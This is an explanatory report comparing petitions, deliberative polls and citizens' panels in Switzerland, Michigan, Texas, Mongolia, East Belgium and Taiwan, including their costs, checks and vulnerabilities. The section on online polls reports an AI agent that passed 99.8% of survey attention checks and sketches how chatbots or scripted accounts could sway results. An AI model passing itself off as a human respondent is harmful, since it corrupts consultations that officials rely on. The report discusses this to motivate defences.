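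Rossi's statement is weak evidence because hardly anybody was looking for forgeries among the certified entries. Clerks certify an entry when they find nothing wrong with it, so a certified forgery would come to light only if somebody asked the voter. Swissinfo's *Collecting of vote signatures to continue in Switzerland as planned* reported that the government decided against follow-up checks. The Chancellery destroys the sheets after a vote without scanning them, so nobody can check the signatures for past initiatives.

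Officials could cheaply check whether a pending initiative has enough genuine signatures by contacting a random sample of signers at their addresses on the electoral roll. Suppose a committee hands in 105,000 certified signatures. The initiative needs 100,000, so it fails only if more than 5,000 signatures, or 4.8%, are false. If officials reached 62 randomly chosen signers and none denied signing, they could say with 95% confidence that the initiative had enough genuine signatures.

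The Chancellery extended its stricter checks to all cantons and petitions in September 2024, with two people examining the sheets for patterns. It gave communes a short online form for reporting suspicions. In its 2026 guide, it asks clerks not to cross out invalid entries, so that analysts can still read them. It also drafted a code of conduct for collectors, which blue News (2025) described as not legally binding.

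Rossi later said that suspected forgeries had fallen and that the peak had passed, according to Swissinfo's *Measures against Swiss ‘signatures scam’ appear to have an effect*. House searches and interrogations probably frightened off some forgers. But the number of suspicious entries would also fall if the remaining forgers had obtained better data.

In September 2026 the Council of States, the upper house of the Swiss parliament, rejected a ban on paid signature collecting (Kleinschmidt (2026), in *Sammeln von Unterschriften gegen Geld bleibt zulässig*). The financial incentive to forge signatures therefore remains. A ban would have favoured parties and unions, whose members can collect signatures, over small groups that have to hire collectors.

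### Michigan's missing candidates

Michigan keeps an image of each voter's signature, which makes copying names from a list much less useful. In 2022 a candidate for governor needed 15,000 valid signatures to get on the primary ballot. That May, the state's Bureau of Elections reported that 36 paid circulators had submitted sheets made up entirely of invalid signatures, at least 68,000 in all, across the petitions of ten candidates for various offices.

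The forgers had been careless. Many entries used voters' old addresses, and some sheets looked "round-tabled", meaning that several people had passed them around and each signed a line so that the handwriting varied. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief and a leading Republican candidate, submitted about 21,000 signatures, and the bureau accepted about 10,000. The state's election board split two to two along party lines on whether to let him and others run, which kept them off the ballot, and the courts did not reinstate them. In all, five Republican candidates for governor were kept out of the race.

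The bureau said it had no reason to believe the candidates knew about the forgery. They still faced far more severe consequences than the broadband companies did for their contractors' fake comments. This gives future candidates a strong reason to check the signatures they buy, but it is harsh on a campaign that was cheated and on the 10,000 people who really had signed for Craig.

### Signing online

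The UK Parliament's petition site checks signers much less strictly. They give a name, an email address and a postcode, tick a box to say they are British citizens or UK residents, and click a link in an email. In June 2016 a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union collected more than four million signatures, and officials removed about 77,000 as fraudulent. At one point the site's data showed about 39,000 signers in Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

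The 77,000 were under 2% of the total, but they were the easiest fakes to spot. A forger who chose British postcodes and had a supply of email addresses would have left little trace. The light check is tolerable because a petition with 100,000 signatures only gets considered for a debate in Parliament, and MPs can ignore it.

Finland requires much stronger proof of identity. A citizens' initiative needs 50,000 supporters within six months to reach Parliament, and people who sign online log in with their bank credentials or another secure identification. The login slows signing very little. An initiative for same-sex marriage passed 50,000 signatures on its first day in December 2013, and Parliament later approved it. Estonians sign petitions to their parliament with their national digital identity, and parliament takes up any petition with at least 1,000 signatures.

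Swiss voters have been wary of electronic identity. They rejected one plan in 2021, with 64% against, and later approved a state-run version with only 50.39% in favor (heise online, *Switzerland*). The canton of St. Gallen still began the country's first trial of electronic signature collection on 1 September 2026, for cantonal petitions only (Maron 2026, *St. Gallen startet Pilotversuch mit E-Collecting*). Voters log in through a state system that immediately checks them against the roll, so no clerk has to certify the signatures.

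National trials of electronic signature collection have not yet started. Netzwoche's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für E-Collecting ist bereit für die Schlussabstimmung* (2024), a page last updated in June 2026, reported that both chambers had agreed on trials limited in duration and possibly to certain places, and that only a formal final vote remained. The government is due to decide at the end of 2026 whether to start them. The lower house had already refused to make signing digital-only.

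With an identity login, a copied name and birth date are no longer enough to forge a signature, as they can be on paper. But a paper forger must write out every line, whereas somebody who broke into a central platform might add thousands of signatures at once. Participants in a public consultation listed this kind of tampering among the threats, along with insiders, identity theft and attacks that take the site offline at a critical moment. Bundeskanzlei's *E-Collecting* (2026) also records a proposal to let voters opt out of signing on paper, which would invalidate any handwritten entry in their name. Opponents replied that this would force every committee to offer electronic signing while it was still on trial.

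### Who loses a voice

More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals, and none of them can sign. Excluding them is reasonable for a petition that leads to a vote of citizens, but it would be a serious loss for a US agency, which must hear any "interested person". An identity check doesn't require this exclusion, which comes from the choice of roll. Estonia, for example, opens its petitions to permanent residents aged 16 and over.

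One advantage of paper is that Swiss voters can sign without a bank account, smartphone or identity card, but they have to write by hand. Those who cannot write may have another voter fill in the sheet, which reveals their view of the proposal to that person. Parldigi (2025), a presentation to Parliament's cross-party group on digital policy, called pen and paper an everyday barrier for 1.9 million people, including those with disabilities or limited mobility. That very broad figure came from campaigners for electronic signing, and many of the people it includes can sign their name.

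According to the same presentation, only 10–30% of the people who begin signing online through the campaign platform WeCollect go on to print, sign and post the form. Electronic signing could therefore bring in several times as many signatures from the same effort. Some participants in the consultation feared this would lead to too many popular votes and suggested raising the signature threshold. Electronic signing would also leave some people out, since about a third of the population lacks basic digital skills by one survey's measure, so offering both paper and electronic signing serves more people than either alone.

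Stricter checks also have drawbacks. In November 2026 the government reported that its measures against forgery were working, while a foundation said that officials had, within a year, struck out about 10,000 signatures that they would once have accepted (Bernet (2026), in *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»*). If the foundation is right, honest signers lost about half as many signatures as the largest alleged forgery involved. A voter can appeal against a rejection or sign again, but may never hear of it because the commune returns the sheet to whoever sent it in.

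### The price of secrecy

A signature reveals a political opinion together with a name, address and date of birth. Swiss law treats this as especially sensitive data. Committees may not reuse it without the signer's express consent, and nobody can inspect the sheets once the Chancellery has them. Communes destroy their lists of signers after the petition has succeeded or failed.

St. Gallen's electronic system records each signature as an encrypted version of the voter's number on the roll, with a new key for every petition, according to Kanton St.Gallen (2025). The system can recognise someone who signs the same petition twice. Because a voter's code differs from one petition to the next, a person who obtained the records without the keys could not work out everything that voter had supported.

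Secrecy also makes forgeries harder to discover. Washington State's public sign-in list let people find their own names on the wrong side. A Swiss voter can ask the commune whether it has recorded a signature in their name, but few would think to ask. The commune could instead send a short notice to everyone it marks as having signed. At roughly a franc per letter, that would cost about 100,000 francs per initiative, compared with the 750,000 a committee would pay for 100,000 signatures at the top price. The notice would have to be discreet, since others in the household might open it.

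### What a petition can replace

A verified petition shows how many identified people support one fixed text. It could replace the sign-in list and the form letter, which also collect names in support of a position someone else wrote, but it cannot replace the docket. If the ferry agency accepted only petitions, the nurse could sign against the cut but would have no space to mention the late hospital shift.

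A signature count doesn't measure public opinion either, because opponents have nowhere to sign. The Swiss don't need it to, since signatures only put a proposal on the ballot and voters then decide. An agency that can't hold a vote could offer something smaller in return for signatures. For example, the ferry agency could promise an evening hearing on the island if 300 registered islanders signed. At a minute per entry, a clerk could check 1,000 signatures in about two working days. A marketing list without dates of birth would be almost useless to a forger, and even with them, someone would have to write out every line by hand.

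At the same minute per entry, checking the signatures for a national initiative takes about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one clerk. More than 2,000 communes share the work, and they may not charge for it. In October 2026, committees opposing two Swiss laws, on the minimum wage and nuclear power, reported more than 100,000 and 130,000 signatures respectively. The Chancellery's counts were much lower, and Urech (2026), in *Gemeinden geschont*, explains that this was partly because authorities had left thousands uncertified to save work. Each referendum needed only 50,000, so checking the rest would have changed nothing. An agency that promises a hearing at 300 signatures can likewise stop checking once it has 300 valid ones.

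## Deliberative polls for Texas electricity planning

Unlike a petition, which counts whoever signs it, a deliberative poll surveys people its organisers choose. James Fishkin, a political scientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, devised the method in 1988. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies serving Texas used it to ask customers how to meet future demand.

### A weekend in six steps

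Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, describe how the Texas polls worked:

1. Interviewers telephoned random households in the company's area and questioned roughly 800 to 1,500 people about energy.
2. At the end of the call, they invited people to a meeting of one or two days. The organisers paid $50 for agreeing to come and $100 to $150 more for attending, and covered hotels and long journeys.
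3. A committee of consumer groups, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users prepared a briefing paper that every member accepted as fair.
4. At the meeting, participants joined random groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator, to discuss the paper and agree on questions.
5. They put the questions to panels of experts with opposing views.
6. They filled in the first questionnaire again.

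A lobbyist with a thousand supporters can't send them to a deliberative poll, because nobody can apply to attend. If a company has a million customers and its interviewers try 2,801 of them, the average in Texas, someone bribing customers in advance would have to pay about 357 of them to expect one seat, even if everyone invited accepted. That one seat out of about 200 would cost about $186,000 at the $520 a head paid for the hired crowd in New Orleans.

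Bribing people after the draw would be cheaper, so organisers should keep the names secret until the meeting ends. Corrupting whoever draws the sample or writes the briefing paper might be cheaper still.

Entergy's Texas company ran one of the eight polls, but participants in Texas got the same money whatever they said, unlike the people Entergy's contractors paid to attend in New Orleans. The payment also brought in people who would not otherwise have given up a weekend for electricity planning.

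### Why hearings weren't enough

Texas electricity companies were regulated monopolies. They had to submit plans for meeting future demand to the state's Public Utility Commission, which required them to take customers' preferences into account.

The companies had already tried focus groups and public meetings. According to Luskin and colleagues, focus groups were small and taught people little. The public meetings attracted well-informed people, but mostly from special interests, and so were "wildly unrepresentative" of customers. The commission therefore required companies to consult scientific samples of the public who had first had a chance to learn about the subject (University of Texas at Austin, 1998).

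| Place | Date | Interviewed | Attended | Margin of error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus Christi | June 1996 | 1,246 | 216 | 6.7 |
| Abilene | August 1996 | 1,230 | 230 | 6.5 |
| Shreveport, Louisiana | August 1996 | 1,478 | 232 | 6.4 |
| El Paso | August 1997 | 859 | 170 | 7.5 |
| Houston | January 1998 | 847 | 192 | 7.1 |
| Beaumont | May 1998 | 998 | 173 | 7.5 |
| Amarillo | October 1998 | 1,330 | 222 | 6.6 |
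| Dallas | October 1998 | 1,298 | 226 | 6.5 |

In all, 1,661 people attended. The margins of error assume a random sample and a 95% confidence level. For the 230 people in Abilene, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 230), or about 6.5 percentage points either way. If 60% of them favoured an option, between 53% and 67% of all customers would probably favour it after attending the same weekend. A 53 to 47 split would be too close to tell which side had a majority among all customers.

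A random sample is also a poor way to collect facts that few people know. If the ferry agency drew 230 of its 5,000 islanders, it would have only a 43% chance of including any of the dozen who work at the mainland hospital, so it would still need the docket to learn about the late shift.

### What the participants changed their minds about

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay something extra for aims such as more wind or solar power, all eight polls | 52% | 84% |
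| Median extra payment per month for renewable energy, by company | $1 to $5 | $1.50 to $6.50 |
| Median extra payment per month for saving energy, by company | $0 in seven of eight | $1 to $3 |
| Said the company should use more renewable energy, Houston | 51% | 76% |
| Knew which agency regulates electricity rates, first three polls | 19% to 31% | 59% to 85% |

The Houston figures come from the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for clean energy. The median payments come from *Listening to Customers* (2003), a report by Lehr, Guild and colleagues for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Lehr and colleagues caution that people spend less than they tell pollsters they will, so the amounts are better for comparing options than for setting a price.

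Over the weekend in Corpus Christi, support for building fossil fuel plants rose from 0.45 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while support for using renewables fell from 0.72 to 0.67. In every poll, more people after the weekend than before it wanted the company to start by reducing the need for electricity. Lehr and colleagues watched more than 100 of the small-group discussions and thought participants had realised that renewable energy could not meet all of a company's needs and that saving energy was cheap.

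Participants learned a good deal, but not on every topic. In Houston, the share who knew which type of customer used the most electricity fell from 70% to 58%.

### From the polls to the law

The companies had not expected these results. They began to include renewable energy in their plans, generally spreading the cost across all customers. In 1999 the legislature passed Senate Bill 7, which required for-profit electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003 Texas had more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity, most of it wind power built in 2001.

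Pat Wood, who chaired the commission, later said of his early days there, "I was not Mr. Tree Hugger." He said his travels around the state and in-depth surveys had convinced him that many customers wanted renewable energy.

How much the polls contributed is uncertain. The conference paper *What Texans want from their electric utility* attributed nearly $200 million of new projects to the polls "more than any other factor". Lehr and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it would be disingenuous to give the polls all the credit for the new rules. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* adds that wind equipment improved and that ranchers and oil producers saw they could make money from wind power.

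Most of this evidence comes from people involved in the polls. Lehr helped organise them, according to The Texas Tribune (2013), and Luskin and colleagues thank two of Lehr's co-authors for their part. Fishkin's centre earned fees from the trademark on "Deliberative Polling". The wind farms exist, but no independent researcher seems to have measured how much of the change came from the polls.

Senate Bill 7 also opened the retail electricity market to competition, but the polls gave legislators little support for this. Participants in the first three polls liked competition less after the weekend, although the briefing papers barely covered it. The later polls did cover it, and their results were mixed. The polls were probably most useful to legislators when the results favoured something that already had organised backers, as renewable energy did.

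### The people who didn't come

In Texas, about 43% of the people interviewers tried to reach gave an interview, and about 18% of those interviewed came to the meeting, so fewer than one in 12 took part overall. That is higher than the 3% who answered the Southern California air regulator, but still low enough to undermine a random sample.

The Texas researchers compared the people who attended with those who gave an interview but stayed home. The two groups differed significantly on 29% of the knowledge questions but on only 6% of the policy questions, about what chance would produce. The people who attended therefore knew more about electricity but held much the same opinions. The comparison leaves out the 57% who never gave an interview, whose opinions are unknown.

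Organisers can avoid low turnout. Fishkin's earlier national polls, which began with interviews in people's homes, drew 20% to 35% of the people originally selected. The organisers in Texas paid people and, according to The Texas Tribune, helped with babysitters. Someone who works weekends or cares for a sick relative would still struggle to come.

### Speakers, groups and second thoughts

Some people suspected that participants had followed a charismatic expert or the loudest person in their group. A single expert is unlikely to have caused the changes, because opinions moved in similar directions at all eight polls, while none of the 231 experts appeared at all eight and 141 appeared only once. The polls could still have shared a bias, such as a format that favoured compromise. None of them had a control group of people who answered both surveys without attending the meeting.

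The evidence that the new opinions lasted comes from Corpus Christi. More than a year after the poll there, the company asked the participants about a plan to charge each customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a wind farm. They found it acceptable and thought the company might do more. Because they answered away from their groups, group pressure is a less likely explanation for their views. But the company was using the survey to defend its plan, and it asked about a much smaller sum than most participants had offered to pay.

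After a weekend studying a subject, participants also no longer think like the public they came from. Some critics in Texas thought the first survey was a better guide to how customers would react to higher bills. They may well be right, which matters if officials want to predict the public's reaction. An ordinary poll on Washington State's income tax, with no briefing papers, came within three points of the eventual vote. A deliberative poll is more useful when people have barely thought about the subject, as with electricity planning. The agency should publish the answers from both surveys, so that nobody mistakes the second set for current public opinion.

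### Mongolia and the briefing papers

Mongolia has made deliberative polls part of changing its constitution. In February 2017 its parliament passed a law on the method, which also covers some local projects and plans for public spaces. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia* describes a poll as legally required before parliament considers an amendment, but Mongolia's law on amending the constitution requires one only for changes to four provisions, including ones on parliament, the president and the prime minister. If participants support a change, parliament must debate it but need not pass it.

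Mongolia held its first national deliberative poll in April 2017. The statistics office chose 1,568 households at random, interviewed 1,515 people and invited 785, of whom 669 came to Ulaanbaatar. Multiplying the interview and attendance rates gives a participation rate of about 82%, compared with under 8% in Texas. The interviewers carried tablets that recorded their location, which made it harder to invent an interview.

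The dispute was about who controlled the information. Opposing interests approved the briefing paper in Texas, whereas in Mongolia the ruling party chose the themes and appointed the whole council in charge, according to *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, by the law professor Odonkhuu (2017). He complained that the booklet arrived only on the day of the meeting and gave five pages to a proposed watchdog, the State Control Organization, but one or two to each of the other issues. He also thought that some questions led people towards answering yes.

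Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017) replied in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*. Zandanshatar, the member of parliament who had proposed the law, also advised Fishkin's centre, by then at Stanford University. They said that two of the questions Odonkhuu quoted were not in the questionnaire and that a third was quoted without its balanced introduction. Every proposal had a page listing arguments for and against, and nearly everyone had received the booklet before the weekend or on arrival.

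They seem to be right about the questions, since the questionnaire is public. Their answer about the booklet is weaker, because a person who gets 59 pages on arrival has little time to read them. In the participants' evaluations, 17% thought their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

Still, the poll went against two proposals backed by powerful politicians, and parliament adopted neither. Support for a second chamber of parliament, an idea mainly from the opposition party, fell from 61% to 30%. Support for letting parliament and local councils elect the president, which the ruling party favoured, ended at 33%.

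Parliament did not always follow the participants, though. *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* (Odonkhuu, 2020) reports that the amendments parliament passed in November 2019 let the prime minister appoint and dismiss cabinet members, which 73% of participants had supported. They also limited presidents to a single six-year term, although support for that had dropped from 61.5% to 41% over the weekend.

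Officials can also choose how to interpret a result. A second poll, in February 2023, had nearly 800 participants. The Stanford lab reports that 82% of those with an opinion supported a larger parliament. That May, parliament voted to expand from 76 members to 126. But Odonkhuu, in *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?*, says the question was about strengthening parliament's capacity to represent citizens, which could have meant more women in parliament or votes for citizens abroad. He also says most participants opposed frequent changes to the constitution.

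Parliament can also change the procedure. On 24 August 2022 it created a special route for amendments that follow a Constitutional Court ruling, and the next day it used that route to amend the constitution. The amended provision was not one of the four that require a poll, but the episode shows how quickly a large majority can rewrite the rules meant to restrain it.

### Time and money

Mongolia organized its polls quickly. The parliament's resolution of 7 April 2017 set the first one for 29 and 30 April, about three weeks later. Parliament passed the resolution for the second on 22 December 2022, and the meeting opened on 14 February 2023, less than eight weeks later. State Great Khural's *Commencement of the Deliberative Meetings* (2023) records that the first survey began on 26 January. Having a government statistics office that already runs national surveys must have helped. The late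 booklet in 2017 suggests that three weeks was too short.

An agency starting from nothing should expect a deliberative poll to take several months, according to *Deliberative Polling*, a guide from the New Jersey transport planning body NJTPA. The guide also places the method among the more expensive ways to consult the public, because the agency must pay for a survey, briefing materials, moderators and analysis.

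There seems to be no published total cost for a recent deliberative poll. In Texas, payments to participants came to roughly $31,000 to $42,000 for an average meeting of 208 people. Prices have about doubled since, so the same payments would now come to $60,000 to $85,000, not counting hotels, meals and staff.

Citizens' assemblies, a type of sortition panel that usually meets for longer, offer a rough cost comparison. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that one in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000 for five weekends. Another in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a city budget of $150,000 but used closer to half a million dollars in resources, counting outside funding and volunteered staff time. A deliberative poll takes only one weekend, but its organizers must house and feed many more people.

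### Online polls and automated moderators

Holding the meeting online removes the need for hotels and travel. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform built at Stanford that also removes the need for most moderators. The software manages the agenda and the order of speakers for groups of ideally 8 to 15 people, and organisers can monitor the rooms in real time. Without the platform, a poll of 230 people would need about 16 moderators.

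democracy.community, reporting on a poll about Californian ballot measures, describes the software as limiting speakers to 45 seconds at a time, encouraging quiet participants to speak and stepping in if people become uncivil. A control group answered the same questions without taking part in the discussions, which the Texas polls lacked. Online meetings make such comparisons cheaper, though not automatic. Of the three online polls that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, one had no control group.

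The platform doesn't reduce the cost of finding a proper sample or writing a fair briefing paper. People without a good internet connection also can't take part unless the organisers lend them equipment.

Online participants could also hand the task to an AI. There seems to be no known case of this in a deliberative poll, but paid online workers have done it. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers they hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks that online surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents.

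Participants who complete a deliberative poll's two surveys at home can easily have a chatbot answer them. Delegating the discussion is harder, but a participant could read out a chatbot's words for 45 seconds, and software can now produce a convincing voice and face. If 20 of 230 participants let a model fill in the final questionnaire, they could move a result by almost nine points, which is more than the sampling error.

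Asking a chatbot to explain the briefing paper might help a shy participant contribute more, but it also brings into the discussion advice that the committee of opposing interests never approved.

A participant who uses AI still holds only one seat. The bigger danger is that one person might get many seats, which depends on how the organisers recruit. Professional polling firms recruited the paid participants for the polls in *Beyond Polarization*. Some such firms draw on panels of people who signed up to take surveys, and random selection does not correct for fake accounts in the panel. Suppose one account in 20 belongs to a script that accepts every invitation, while real people accept at the Texas rate of 18%. Scripts would then fill about 23% of the seats, or 52 out of 230.

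Recruiting by letter from an official address list would prevent this, because only people at listed addresses could be invited. Organisers could then check each person's identity when they join and have them complete the final questionnaire during the live session. They could also seat participants in local libraries, with a staff member in the room and phones put away. Participants would still have to make a short trip, but organisers would not need hotels.

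## Citizens chosen by lot in East Belgium and Taiwan

Since 2019, Belgium's German-speaking Community, known as East Belgium, has chosen residents by lot to advise its parliament. It recruits them by letter, using official registers. In 2024, Taiwan invited people by text message to discuss online deception, and it passed a law against online fraud the same year.

Taiwan called its event an assembly but ran it as a deliberative poll, so its results were poll percentages rather than the written recommendations that a sortition panel normally produces.

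### A council that calls panels

East Belgium has about 77,000 people, and its parliament makes laws on subjects including health and education. On 25 February 2019 it voted unanimously for a permanent scheme of citizen panels. Niessen and Reuchamps, who both helped to design the scheme, describe how it works in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens’ Assembly* (2019).

In East Belgium, a Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former panel members, chooses a topic and calls a panel of 25 to 50 residents to discuss it. Council members serve for 18 months. Panel members are drawn by lot from the municipal registers. Anyone aged 16 or over can be drawn, including foreign residents, but holders of most public offices cannot take part.

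The panel hears experts and writes recommendations, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a four-fifths majority. The recommendations are not binding, but a parliamentary committee and the responsible minister must say whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any refusal. They discuss their answers with the panel in public and report on progress a year later.

Parliament gave the scheme €90,000 in 2019, a little over €1 per resident. The citizens' assemblies in Petaluma and Fort Collins spent far more, though it is unclear whether the Belgian figure includes staff salaries. Members received €64 for a meeting of up to four hours and €128 for a longer one. A panel on affordable housing met six times, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. Fifty people attending six long meetings at the 2019 rate would receive a total of €38,400, or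 43% of the annual budget.

The process is also slow. Residents suggested topics for the housing panel in spring 2021, the panel finished in February 2022, and the follow-up in Parliament was designed to last about another year.

### What happened to 44 recommendations

In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies* (2024), Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues classified Parliament's final answers to the first two panels. Niessen and Reuchamps were also on this team, so they were partly assessing their own design.

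| Parliament's answer | Care panel | Inclusive education panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Parliament accepted 8 of the 44 recommendations (18%) in full and refused 9. Some of the major changes altered a recommendation's purpose. The care panel wanted several kinds of nursing course, with easy transfers between them, to attract more students. The government feared that this would lower standards and said it couldn't act without Belgium's other language communities. It instead proposed easier entry for people who already had a lower care qualification.

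Full acceptance is weak evidence of influence, because several of these recommendations matched reforms that the government had already begun. Some refusals are also weak evidence of politicians' attitudes, because they concerned themed days and similar gestures that Parliament considered symbolic. The pandemic interrupted both panels, causing them to lose members and probably making their proposals worse.

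*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German site about citizens' assemblies, gives a more favorable total of 41 recommendations from the first four panels that had some effect after Parliament adopted them, whole or modified. Twenty of these were among the housing panel's 45 recommendations. Every care home now has a council of residents' relatives, and nursing students can get a scholarship that they must repay if they later work as nurses outside East Belgium.

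Carnegie UK (2026) also credits the scheme with a ban on smartphones in schools. One panel proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total one, which began in 2025. The panels may have hastened the ban, but the rest of Belgium also restricted phones in schools that year.

### From 10,000 letters to 50 seats

An organiser who wants 50 people has to invite many more, because most people refuse. In 2019 East Belgium wrote to 1,000 residents to fill places on its first council, and 115 said yes. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports a usual acceptance rate of only 2–5%.

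Organisers therefore hold two lotteries. The first decides who gets an invitation, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. The second draws the panel from that pool, subject to quotas, which limit how many members may have a given trait. A quota might require 24 to 26 women on a panel of 50.

If an agency sends 10,000 letters and 4% of people accept, it has 400 volunteers for 50 seats, and a plain draw would give each a 12.5% chance. But suppose 30% of adults have a degree and 60% of the volunteers do, because graduates accept more often. To match the population, the panel needs 15 of the 240 graduates and 35 of the 160 others. Each graduate then has a 6.3% chance of being chosen, and each of the others has a 21.9% chance.

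With quotas for a single trait, the agency can draw names separately from each group. With quotas for age, sex, region and education together, even finding a valid panel is a hard computing problem, and the software's search method affects people's chances. An older program filled the seats one at a time, avoiding anybody likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on ten real pools. In the largest, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03%. Such people tended to have several traits that were already too common in the pool, as an elderly graduate might in the example.

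The replacement, called LEXIMIN, finds a set of valid panels and assigns each a probability. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

The last step can be a public draw. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers listed 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines to pick one. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them. To rig this draw, someone would have had to tamper with the list beforehand, and volunteers might have noticed.

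### What quotas cannot correct

Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers measure. If 20% of adults follow politics closely, among graduates and non-graduates alike, and these people are four times as likely as others to accept an invitation, they would make up about half of those who accept, and a quota for education would not change that share.

| | All adults | 400 volunteers | 50 members |
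|---|---|---|---|
| Have a degree | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Follow politics closely | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The education quota is met exactly, but the panel still has about 25 keen followers of politics when it should have 10. Organisers could add a quota for political interest if they knew how common it was in the population, but a panel can also be unrepresentative in ways that nobody has thought to ask about.

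De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, tested this on 86 real lotteries. They removed one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and checked how often the selected panels met it anyway. For many of the removed quotas, LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting them, because it draws from a small set of panels and none of those fit. Their method, which chooses at random among all valid panels, was more likely to meet the missing quota. It produced a panel in 78 of the 86 cases. It cannot change who is in the pool, though, so in the example it would also pick about 25 people who follow politics closely.

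Low acceptance also makes a panel easier to capture. Suppose a campaign's supporters are 1% of adults, all of whom have promised to accept if invited. Of the 10,000 letters, 100 reach supporters. The other 9,900 bring in 396 volunteers, so supporters make up a fifth of the pool and can expect about 10 of the 50 seats. At East Belgium's 11.5% acceptance rate, they would get about 8% of the seats. If under 1% accepted, as in Taiwan, they would get more than half.

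Nobody seems to have tried this. It would take hundreds of thousands of disciplined supporters in a large country, but fewer than 800 in East Belgium. The best defence is a higher acceptance rate, which costs money.

Volunteers can also lie on the form. In the example, a graduate who hides their degree raises their chance of selection from about 6% to about 22%, and the lie is very hard to prove. LEXIMIN is particularly vulnerable to lying. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that it raises low chances without regard to how high others become, so a person who claims a rare enough mix of traits may be almost sure of a seat. But a liar must first be invited, which limits how many seats a group can gain by lying.

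### Taiwan's 200,000 text messages

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly, described in its *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry sent 200,000 texts to random mobile numbers through 111, the government's official messaging service, and received 1,760 valid replies. The 447 participants met by video for an afternoon in 44 small groups, using Stanford's automated moderating platform. The assembly took place less than seven weeks after experts met to review the reading material. The ministry does not seem to have published the cost.

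The organisers matched participants to the population by sex, age and region but not by education, and about 88% had a college degree or higher, far above the national share. They also aimed for about half of the participants to need a computer or the internet at work, but 93% did.

Some seats were not filled by lot. The organizers planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals by sending the survey link to companies and through online social networks. This is a sensible way to find expertise, but unlike random invitations, it lets anyone who receives a forwarded link apply.

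Participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", meaning accurate and trustworthy information. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for this, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% therefore agreed with both statements, although the two can't both bear primary responsibility. A panel writing a single recommendation would have had to choose between them, or at least divide the work.

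Percentages show when participants change their minds, which a finished text does not. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points over the afternoon, to 55.6%. The advantage of a written recommendation is that officials can accept, amend or refuse it, and have to say which. But a badly written one can be useless. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Parliament found some of East Belgium's early recommendations too vague to turn into law. Panels now explain their reasons more fully, so that lawmakers can work with the idea even if the wording is unusable.

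### Did the assembly lead to the law?

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 imposes large fines on social media platforms that leave up certain fake content, such as false videos of celebrities, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*.

In a talk transcribed on SayIt, a speaker who said "we" had sent the texts gave the assembly much of the credit. According to the speaker, participants discussed mandatory digital signatures, liability for investment scams, and slowing connections to TikTok if it refused the liability rules. The speaker said the government put the rules into effect and there were "no deepfake scams anymore" on Taiwanese social media.

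The ministry's report supports only part of this. Its list of participants' views includes heavy fines for platforms, which 85.5% supported after the discussion, down 4.4 points from before. The list does not include signed advertisements or slower connections, and scams were not among the four official discussion topics. According to the report, the results correspond to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed.

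The government was already moving in this direction. According to *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), the government and parliament fundamentally shifted their priorities towards tackling fraud in 2022. The assembly therefore probably gave the government public backing for a law it already wanted. That backing has some value, especially against powerful companies, but it is different from citizens setting the policy.

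Online fraud also continues. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that Taipei police arrested six people in February 2026 over a fake online romance that cost a woman $225,000. The case doesn't disprove the speaker's narrower claim about deepfakes, though the speaker gave no figures for it in that passage.

### Advice without a mandate

Voters did not elect the panel members and cannot remove them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in 2015 that letting such panels shape policy means asking everyone else to defer blindly to a few people whose views changed in discussions the rest of the public never had.

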